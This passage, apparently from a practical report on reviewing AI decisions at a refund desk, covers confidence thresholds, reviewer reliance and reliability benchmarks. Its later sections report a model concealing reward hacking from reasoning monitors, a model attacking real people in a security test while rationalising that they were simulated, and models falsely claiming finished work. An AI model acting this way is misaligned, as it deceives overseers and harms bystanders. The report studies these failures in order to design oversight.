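| 60% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
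| 70% | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| 80% | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| 90% | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |

The formula and the test seem to disagree because the classifier's confidence figures were too low. Subtracting one row of the table from another shows that it was right on about 85% of tickets with a confidence of 60% to 70%. That is above the 80% break-even point, so routing them automatically saved money. It was right on only about 73% of tickets in the 50% to 60% range, which people should handle. If Gupta had applied the 80% threshold to the uncorrected confidence figures, each ticket would have cost 18% more.

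Because the costs were assumptions, Gupta repeated the analysis with 16 combinations of them. In 14, the policy chosen in advance cost less on the test tickets than either routing everything automatically or sending everything to people. All of these figures are based on the assumption that people route every ticket correctly.

Gupta also tried four language models, each with and without examples, on 1,000 of the test tickets. None got more than 47.7% right. Gupta then used other tickets to correct the models' confidence scores and applied the 80% threshold. Seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 tickets, all correctly. For GPT-4o mini with examples, the correction lowered confidence from 100% to 48% on every ticket. That is close to its actual accuracy of 46%, but a score that is the same for every ticket doesn't show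 which ones the model got wrong.

These models are old, and they were given at most 24 examples and no definitions of categories such as "Miscellaneous", so we can learn little from the experiment about how well a current model with proper instructions would route tickets. It does show that a threshold can keep a weak system from doing harm, but the system then automates almost nothing.

A more elaborate measure of uncertainty may not save money either. In the river study, Yu and colleagues combined six signals to estimate the chance of error. This estimate ranked errors slightly better than the program's own confidence did (an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869), but the resulting policy cost the equivalent of 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. It sent 44% of days to a reviewer, against 31% for Chow's rule. The refund desk can start with stated confidence and add other signals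 only if they lower the cost on its own cases.

### READY: how much review a reliability target requires

An organisation may find it easier to name a success rate it needs than to put a price on every error. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, start from such a target. Their method, developed at Scale AI, finds the cheapest review policy that meets the target and then tests it on new cases. Reliability here is the success rate of the model and its reviewers together:

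reliability = coverage × success rate on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' success rate

The researchers applied the method to 16 systems and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the system searches a patient's record to check whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", cites its evidence, and states its confidence. A clinician reviews the audit if the confidence is below a threshold. No clinicians took part in the experiment, so the researchers assumed a clinician would be right 90% of the time.

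They split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On one half, they chose the threshold that needed the least review while reaching the target plus a margin of 5 points. They then fixed the threshold and applied it to the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of its estimated reliability, at 95% confidence, reached the target. These are eight of the results for a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of confidence | Cases reviewed | Reliability | Lower bound |
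|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.680 | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 66.4% | 0.711 | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% |
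| MiniMax M3 | 66.4% | 0.676 | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating right audits from wrong ones. The reliability figures imply that about 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's accepted audits were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right audits from wrong ones, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

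GLM-5.2's point estimate reached the target, but the model failed the test because its lower bound was 3.5 points short. Better reviewers couldn't have made it pass at that threshold, since they would have seen only 11% of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement on the first half sent every case to clinicians, so the model technically qualified but saved them no work.

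Coarse confidence values also make results at a single target unreliable for ranking systems. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better AUROC than MiniMax M3 and the same accuracy, yet it needed nearly twice as much review because the threshold available to it overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing systems at several targets helps. At 71%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each sent about 12% of cases to review, although GPT-5.4 failed to qualify. At 80%, GPT-5.4 sent 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 sent 41.6%.

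A threshold that only just meets a target on the cases used to choose it will often miss that target on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues tried 31 targets for each system, or 496 policies in all. With the 5-point margin, 95% of the policies qualified on the second half, compared with 46% without it.

The assumption about clinicians matters at least as much. Because they are right 90% of the time, no policy in the experiment could exceed 90% reliability. By a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its cases, largely because the target plus the margin already equals 90%. When the researchers varied the assumption, the required review changed sharply:

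| Assumed success of reviewers | Average review, all targets and systems | GPT-5.4 at the 76% target | Claude Sonnet 5 at the 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the difference between the two systems almost disappears, so someone choosing between them needs to know how good the reviewers are. The researchers also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each chosen policy would still qualify, which was 68% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. An organisation can compare figures like these with its own reviewers' past success rate.

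The average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8% when a successful audit also had to be free of serious faults in how the system reached its answer. At the 76% target, the share for two Gemini Flash systems rose from about 38% to 100%.

Chatrath and colleagues also tested a policy that sent every "indeterminate" answer to a clinician, along with any yes or no below the confidence threshold. It needed slightly less review on average, 48.9% of cases compared with 53.0%, although they had expected it to waste clinicians' time because "indeterminate" is sometimes the right answer. Systems were right on 49% of their indeterminate answers and 76% of the others. The refund desk should therefore check whether simple facts, such as a gift-card payment or a decision to refuse, predict mistakes better than confidence does. It would have to repeat this check, because such a pattern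 can disappear when the model or the requests change.

### Testing the refund desk's threshold and repeating the test

The refund desk can follow this procedure. It chooses its policy using the 400 requests it used to compare the models, and finds that sending clerks only the requests model B abstains on is cheapest. It then keeps that policy unchanged and runs model B on the 200 held-out random cases. Suppose the model decides 170 of them, gets 160 right, and leaves 30 to clerks who are right 90% of the time. The estimated reliability is (160 + 27) / 200, or 93.5%.

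With 160 successes in 170, the true success rate could be as low as about 90.2%, at 95% confidence. The lower bound for the whole desk is therefore 0.85 × 90.2% + 0.15 × 90%, or about 90%. The policy would pass if the shop had set a target of 90%, but not 92%.

A pass applies only to the arrangement that the shop tested. Chatrath and colleagues give rules for what to repeat after a change, which at the refund desk would work like this:

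| What changes | What the shop has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The costs, the target or the assumed accuracy of clerks | Recalculate the policy from the saved results. | Clerks' pay rises from $30 to $36 an hour. |
| The definition of success | Regrade the saved trials if they contain everything the new check needs, and rerun the others. | The customer must now learn when the money will arrive. |
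| The model, its instructions, its tools or the kind of request | Run the cases again and repeat the whole procedure, with new cases if the requests have changed. | The supplier releases a new version, or the desk starts to take warranty claims. |

The researchers also require new held-out cases whenever someone changes a policy after seeing the held-out results. The pay rise in the first row would raise the cost of a review to $4.80 and lower the threshold for a $20 error from 70% to 66%. The shop could calculate the new threshold in a minute, but if the change affected which requests went to the clerks, the shop would have to draw and grade new cases before relying on it.

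## Whether a model that admits uncertainty is safer to control

Control here means that the people responsible for a system can notice its errors, stop them before they do harm, and correct the ones that get through. At the refund desk, clerks must spot a wrong refund, hold the payment, and recover the money if it has already been paid out.

The argument for a model that admits uncertainty is that clerks can't check every request, and its abstentions give them a reason to check some before others. In the comparison on 400 requests, model A decided all of them and got 56 wrong, while model B abstained on 60 and got 20 wrong. If clerks check 60 of model A's decisions at random, they will find about 8 errors, or one in every seven reviews. If they instead review the 60 requests on which model B abstained, and the two models differ only on those requests, 36 will be ones that model A got wrong,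 or three in every five reviews. Either set of reviews takes eight hours, but the second prevents more than four times as many errors and leaves 20 wrong decisions undetected instead of 48.

Model B also pays nothing when it abstains. Model A pays every time, unless separate software holds the payment.

### The same 60 reviews for both models

A random list is an unfair test of model A. Even if it never abstains, it can output a confidence level for each decision, and the shop can hold the 60 decisions with the lowest confidence. If these include 36 of its 56 errors, 20 errors remain, the same number as with model B. If they include more than 36, model A is easier to control than model B.

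To see how good model A's confidence has to be, suppose the figures for its right decisions and for its wrong ones form two bell curves of equal width, with the wrong decisions centred lower. The number of errors the clerks catch then depends on the AUROC of its confidence:

| AUROC of model A's confidence | Errors among its 60 least confident decisions | Errors left in the other 340 |
|---|---|---|
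| 0.50 (no information) | 8 | 48 |
| 0.71 | 19 | 37 |
| 0.80 | 26 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 42 | 14 |

Model A needs an AUROC of about 0.90 to match model B. That is higher than the best of the eight READY systems compared earlier, which had 0.71 on clinical audits, and higher than the six models in Dai and Wang's study, which had between 0.74 and 0.88. The AUROC it needs depends on the shape of the curves, though. If model A used only two confidence values, one for the 60 doubtful decisions and one for all the others, it would match model B with an AUROC of 0.79.

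Model B's abstentions are also unusually well placed, covering 64% of the errors it would otherwise have made and only 7% of its correct decisions. In the I-CALM experiments, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's abstentions covered 50% of its errors and 12% of its correct answers. Suppose a model C would be as accurate as model A if it answered every request, but it abstains on 60 requests regardless of whether it would get them wrong. Its supplier could truthfully advertise that it admits uncertainty on 15% of its work, but clerks would receive 52 requests that it could have handled correctly and 8 that it couldn't, and 48 errors would remain.

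Experiments don't clearly favour either approach. A confidence cut-off did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini and worse for the other two models, and in the simulated healthcare work no cut-off improved on the models' own choices. The shop should therefore compare models by the errors left after the same number of reviews, not by how much uncertainty they express.

A confident model with a cut-off does have more parts that can fail, because the model has to state a confidence score and the software has to read it and hold the payment. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent ways of asking for confidence in the same answer could change the scores enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. A small edit to the refund desk's instructions could therefore release payments that the software used to hold. Rewording can also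 change how often a model abstains, but no payment is released when the model abstains.

### What reviewers do with a doubt

These calculations treat a doubtful request like any other work for a clerk. But a reviewer may see the model's guess, which can influence the review.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines two kinds of error in how people rely on an AI, using cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switches to. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person doesn't switch to. A useful expression of doubt would reduce over-reliance more than it raises under-reliance.

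*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier experiment suggested the wording matters. People relied less on a model's wrong answers when these began "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective at reducing this reliance.

Villavicencio and colleagues then tested more detailed displays of uncertainty. In their study, 192 people without medical jobs each answered eight hard medical questions. Everyone saw the same prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty display. Each of the other groups saw one type of display: a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words with the highest uncertainty.

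| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One figure for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A figure for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display made people more accurate, and the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Shaded words made people agree with the model more often overall. People who saw a figure for each step checked less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. More detail about the model's uncertainty seems to have replaced outside checks for some of them.

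The single figure may have helped people a little in choosing which answers to check. That group reported using a web search on 51% of the questions the model got wrong and 40% of those it got right. The extra searches didn't produce better answers, perhaps because the questions were too hard for people without medical training. One participant described checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half of the questions wrong. A refund clerk can check much more easily, because the order record usually shows whether the model is right. The researchers also suspect that the model's figures were too confident to be of much use, so the study is a weak test of whether well-placed doubts help, but a stronger reason not to assume that a confidence bar on the clerk's screen will improve the clerk's decisions.

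The evidence against confident guesses is clearer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which an AI's advice was wrong. People who had access to the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They answered more questions than people without the AI, but were right about a third as often, and their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes restored some of their caution. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiment can't show whether an ordinary AI would help or harm these people overall, but it does show that a confident wrong answer can remove a reviewer's doubt, which may have been the last protection against the error.

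Commercial pressure discourages developers from training models to admit doubt. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) notes that the people whose preferences developers use in training tend to prefer answers that sound certain.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) comes closest to the clerk's situation, because it studied how people handled 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. When people instead answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, the gap between the cases where it was right and those where it was wrong didn't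 appear.

That suggests hiding the guess, at a price. Suppose clerks review the 60 doubtful decisions from model A, of which 36 are wrong:

| | Clerks start from scratch | Clerks see the model's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Cost of clerks' time | $240 | $90 |
| Errors after review | 6 | 18 |
| Cost of errors at $20 each | $120 | $360 |
| Total | $360 | $450 |

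The second column assumes that clerks approve half of the wrong guesses and never change a correct one. The time they save is worth $150, the cost of seven and a half errors. Showing the guess would therefore save money only if clerks approved at most 13 of the 36 wrong ones. If a model abstains without proposing a refund, no guess can influence the clerk. Model A can have the same advantage if the software hides its proposal until the clerk has decided.

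The clerks' confidence also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 decisions, made by 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own and 36% when they were most sure. The sample is small and the analysis was exploratory, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds at the refund desk, a new clerk handling an unfamiliar kind of claim is the most likely to approve whatever the model proposes.

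### Reviewers with different experience

People may also respond to abstention itself. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other received it on only some and was told that the AI advised selectively. The researchers actually chose at random which decisions came without advice, and all the advice given was sound, so any effect had to come from the experience of working with a selective adviser.

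People who rated their own expertise highly accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while those who rated it low tended to accept less. The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort: confident people have to weigh each recommendation against their own judgment, and an AI that abstains spares them some of this work, while less confident people still face the decision and may wonder why the help has stopped. Among the self-rated experts, acceptance fell over repeated decisions, and abstention slowed the decline. Exploratory results suggest abstention also made them more accurate.

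This is a reason to choose model B for the refund desk if experienced clerks do the reviews. It is also a reason to give new clerks more than a blank request. The model could list the evidence it found and name the fact it couldn't establish, without proposing an amount. But accepting more advice helps only if the advice is good, as it always was in the experiment. Model B gets 20 of its 340 decisions wrong without any warning, and a clerk who trusts it more because it sometimes gives no answer may be less likely to notice these errors.

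### More doubts than the clerks can handle

A model can express so many doubts that people stop paying attention to them. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2022 field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because they were too demanding to evaluate. They also cite a 2017 study of alert fatigue, the tendency of clinicians to accept fewer of a system's recommendations when it makes too many.

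Suppose the shop could make model A's cut-off stricter, so that it flags 180 decisions containing 50 of the 56 errors instead of 60 decisions containing 36. If clerks catch 90% of the errors in the short list, they stop about 32. To do better with the long list, they have to catch at least 65% of its errors. Their catch rate may fall below that, because they would have three times as many decisions to review and about seven in ten would be correct. A clerk who has approved several in a row without finding an error may approve the next without reading it.

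Delays also affect which doubts deserve a review. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, analyse a system whose experts serve a queue. The threshold for escalation falls as the queue grows. If no more requests arrive, their formula for the waiting cost of clearing b requests is

waiting cost = c × b × (b + 1) / (2μ)

Adding a request to the queue raises the total waiting cost by c × (b + 1) / μ, where c is the cost of keeping one request waiting for one time slot and μ is the chance that the experts finish a request in a given slot.

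Suppose a clerk at the refund desk finishes exactly one request every 8 minutes, and each request costs 5 cents for every 8 minutes it waits. With 39 requests in the queue, one more adds $2 in waiting costs to the $4 review. With 119, it adds $6. If an error costs $20 and clerks are right 90% of the time, escalation is worthwhile when the model's confidence is below about 70% with an empty queue, 60% with 39 requests waiting and 40% with 119. The threshold would fall further if new requests kept arriving.

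A model that guesses has an advantage on a busy day, because the shop can release model A's less doubtful decisions and accept the extra errors. Model B's abstentions contain no decision to release, so those customers have to wait. The shop could get the same flexibility by asking model B for a best guess after each abstention and keeping it hidden unless the queue grew too long. With either model, the rule that clerks handle refunds above $200 should stay in force, because a long queue doesn't reduce the cost of a large mistake.

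Saketos and colleagues also note that the system gets feedback on the model's accuracy only when an expert reviews the case. If a confidence level looks reliable after a few lucky reviews, the system may start to accept everything at that level, and no later review would reveal the mistake. Their method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. A refund desk that reviews only low-confidence requests will likewise learn nothing about the model's errors on the rest.

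### Doubts under training pressure

A model that admits uncertainty when it should may stop doing so in a later version. Training adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, so if admitting uncertainty lowers the reward, the model may learn to stop admitting it while its behavior stays the same or gets worse.

An accident at Google in 2026 produced evidence of this for another kind of admission. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking, and may discuss the shortcut in their written reasoning before they give an answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Cheng (2026), in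 *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

- The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% applied to the number of hacks, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the run only by reading the model's reasoning would have counted fewer hacks, even though the total had risen.

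Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any released model. It also concerned shortcuts discussed in reasoning, so it doesn't show that training would remove an "I don't know" addressed to a clerk. But both kinds of statement can lower a model's reward, and a developer can easily penalise either by accident. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

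Written reasoning can be incomplete even without such a penalty. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025) warned that a model's written reasoning may not report what led to its answer. A reasoning log with no doubts is therefore weak evidence that the model had no reason to doubt.

The refund desk doesn't train its own model, but it can create a similar pressure when it edits the instructions. Suppose a manager tries several versions and keeps the one that escalates least, which cuts model B's abstentions from 60 to 30 and saves four hours of clerks' time, worth $120. If model B is right on only 40% of the 30 requests it now decides, it makes 18 more errors, which cost $360. A report that counts only escalations would show this change as an improvement. The shop should use graded cases to judge every change by the errors among decisions that carry no warning,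 and should never make fewer escalations a target on its own.

A model's honest doubts are still a good guide, but only while nobody rewards the model for hiding them, so the shop also needs evidence beyond what the model says. It already needs such evidence to catch false claims that work is complete, which some models make even when nobody has penalised them for admitting a gap.

### Doubt about facts and restraint in action

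Admitting uncertainty helps with errors a model makes because it doesn't know something, such as whether a kettle arrived cracked. It may not help at all when a model recognises that an action is harmful and takes it anyway.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI models took harmful actions against real people who were not involved in the test. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. Its researchers then simulated the situation to find out why the model had acted as it did.

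Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were only part of the simulation. The problem was especially marked in this model, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

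A test of stated uncertainty would have missed this failure. The model could answer correctly about the harm when asked, but its actions did not match that answer. Järviniemi and colleagues add that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, since a reader may mistake them for honest errors about the facts.

A cybersecurity test gives a model far more opportunity to do damage than a refund desk does, so its rates don't apply to the refund desk. The shop can still use the test's method on its 40 rare and severe cases. In one set of trials, the model handles the request. In a separate set, the shop gives it the same file and asks whether the payment would break the policy. If the model identifies the violation in 38 cases but pays in 5 of those, asking it to report uncertainty is unlikely to help with those 5. The shop should block the model from paying a new card without approval.

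A model may also excuse a bad payment by writing that the account looks like a test account. That would be true at the refund desk, because the test payment system moves no money. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. The shop should count such a payment as a severe failure, since the model could make the same argument about a real customer.

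A model's admissions of uncertainty still matter for safety, because most of the errors in the earlier tests were ordinary ones, such as a wrong amount or a misread rule, and clerks can use those admissions to find them. It makes sense to allocate clerks' time according to the model's doubts, and to use permissions and payment limits to prevent actions with unacceptable consequences, regardless of the model's stated confidence.

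### When the claim holds

If a shop knows only that one model abstains and another always answers, it has a mild reason to choose the one that abstains. An abstention holds the payment without extra software and doesn't show a clerk a wrong answer. Once the shop has measured the errors each model leaves after the same number of reviews, it should base its choice on those measurements instead.

The model that admits uncertainty is safer to control if it meets these conditions:

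| Condition | How the refund desk can check it |
|---|---|
| Its doubts fall mainly on its errors. | Compare the errors left after 60 reviews with those left by the other model when clerks take its 60 least confident decisions. |
| A doubt stops the action. | Confirm in the payment records that no money moves before a clerk decides. |
| Reviewers correct the doubtful cases. | Plant wrong proposals among the requests they review, and count how many they approve. |
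| The doubts fit the time available. | Compare the number of escalations in a busy week with the hours the clerks have. |
| Nobody rewards the model for hiding doubts. | After every change, check whether errors without a warning have risen. |
| Severe actions have limits that ignore the model's confidence. | Try to make the model pay $5,000 to a new card, and confirm that the payment system refuses. |

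The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because a clerk's approval looks the same in the records whether or not the clerk has read the file. A supervisor could test the reviews by planting 20 wrong proposals over a month and canceling any of those payments that a clerk approves. If clerks approve 8 of them, their reviews stop only about 60% of the errors that reach them, give or take roughly 20 points. Hiding the model's guess or giving clerks fewer requests an hour would then probably improve control more than using a model that expresses more doubt.

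## Checking that the results are stable and hold in live use

The refund desk's policy passed its test on the 200 held-out requests, with model B and the clerks together getting an estimated 93.5% right. But the test ran model B only once on each request, in the customer's original words, with every tool working. After launch, other customers will describe the same problems differently, the carrier will change its date format, and the payment system will sometimes time out. The shop needs to know before launch how much such changes affect the result, and to notice afterwards if the result stops holding.

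### Repeating and disturbing the cases

| Extra trial | At the refund desk | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the case unchanged. | Run the kettle request five times. | Two customers with the same claim could get different decisions. |
| Rephrase the request. | The customer writes "kettle came w/ cracked base, refund pls". | The decision depends on wording as well as facts. |
| Change the data format. | The delivery date arrives as "4 Mar 2026" where it used to be "2026-03-04". | A routine software update could break the desk. |
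| Inject a tool fault. | The order lookup times out or returns nothing. | The model gives up, makes up the result, or repeats an action that had already worked. |

The shop needs to repeat test runs even if it turns off the model's deliberate randomness. Rabanser and colleagues turned it off wherever a model allowed it, and agents still succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The researchers attribute the remaining variation to causes a customer can't control, such as rounding and the changing load on the supplier's servers.

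A changed request must keep the facts that determine the right answer. If the rewrite drops the word "cracked", the right answer changes. The date "03/04/2026" could mean 3 April or 4 March, which could decide the case under a 30-day return rule. If the carrier really sends dates in this format, the shop should fix the data feed before attributing errors to the model.

The worst time for a timeout is just after a payment. If a $40 payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, a model that retries will pay $80 in total. At least a few of the injected faults should occur between payment and confirmation.

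The shop runs these trials on the 200 random cases it set aside for adjustments, so that the held-out cases stay unused. It also needs a baseline for how often decisions change without any rephrasing. Suppose model B changes its decision on 6% of requests when the shop runs them twice unchanged, and on 8% when the shop rephrases them. Most of the changes in that 8% then have nothing to do with the wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of comparison of a model with itself in its method.

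### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton ran all four kinds of trial. The February 2026 version of their study covered 14 models. The final version covers 15, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so it doesn't include today's newest models.

The researchers tested agents on two benchmarks, the 165-question validation set of GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to the 26 tasks without known errors. GAIA's questions require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent tried every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also gave it five paraphrases of each task, changed the format of its data and tools, and injected faults into 20% of its tool calls. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

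Twelve measures fall under four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether an agent behaves the same way each time | Outcomes, types and order of actions, and cost across the five runs |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives a disturbance | Accuracy with paraphrases, new formats or faults, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether confidence is informative | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score |
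| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how badly | A model judge's reading of the full transcripts |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

For a task with success rate p over its runs, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The February version mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains and corrects the mistake.

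The main finding held after the correction. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

I think the scales exaggerate this contrast somewhat. On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails the same way every time gets the maximum score for outcome consistency, so the least accurate agent scored 0.80 on that measure, while one with 67% accuracy scored 0.69. Reliability therefore starts high and has less room to rise. The six most accurate agents also have the six best reliability scores. The study is good evidence that a buyer can't infer reliability from an accuracy score, but weaker evidence that reliability has stalled.

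The results on confidence matter more for the refund desk. Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Even on τ-bench, which is closer to refund work, accepting only the most confident results helped two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and the gains were modest. These estimates are rough because there were 26 tasks, but a shop that relies on a confidence cut-off still has to test it on its own cases.

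Paraphrasing requests lowered accuracy more than technical problems did. Most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy when formats changed or tools failed, but scores for paraphrases ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. This surprised the researchers, since a failed tool sounds worse than a casually worded request.

The faults were milder than you might expect from the 20% rate, though. In the published code, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 2% of all calls, get past it. Only 2% of the injected faults were empty responses. In their experiments on failed lookups, Sethi and colleagues found that models made things up mostly when a tool returned nothing useful and reported no error. The refund desk should therefore inject mainly silent faults, such as an empty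 order history or a record cut off halfway.

Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which a refund desk has to avoid.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variants with changes such as different names or a different layout. They ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 questions and estimated how often a model would get a whole family right, meaning all 16 tries at four per question.

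| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try and by 29 points when a model must be right on all 16 tries. The gap grows partly because small error rates compound over repeated tries. Across the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

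Among the 12 best models, when a family had any failure, usually only one of its four variants was affected. A shop that tests a single wording of the kettle request would probably miss that kind of weakness. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models did, so a failed variant is worth examining before attributing it to chance.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, often by miscounting or misjudging a position. The refund desk should report results for requests with photos separately, since a clerk may immediately see a crack that the model misses. More reasoning is unlikely to fix these misreadings. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort cut its score on all 16 tries from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision questions.

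The exam makes models look worse than a random set of easy questions would, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed and counted refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its score on the strict measure by 4.4 points.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. Four people answered each family's original question, and all four were right on 86 of the 136, or 63%. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all four tries for 97.5% of all the questions. This is only a loose comparison, because four different people are not the same as four runs of one model. Before the shop requires a model to get 16 out of 16, it should find out how often four of its clerks would agree on the same refund.

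These were single questions without tools. Longer work may be less stable. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues saw Claude Opus 5 drop from 66.5% on single trials to 47.5% over 20. The single-trial rate still determines how many wrong refunds the shop should expect in a month. The stricter measures help the shop learn whether it can predict which requests will go wrong.

### What 400 cases can show

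Model A decided 344 of 400 requests correctly, or 86%, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from 82.6% to 89.4%, which means 1,060 to 1,740 wrong decisions in a month of 10,000 requests. The shop would need four times as many cases to halve the margin.

Rare failures are harder to check. Even if 400 random cases contain no severe errors, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 75 a month. To rule out more than one a month, the shop would need about 30,000 random cases without a severe error. No refund desk will run a test that large, so the shop has to control severe errors with payment limits.

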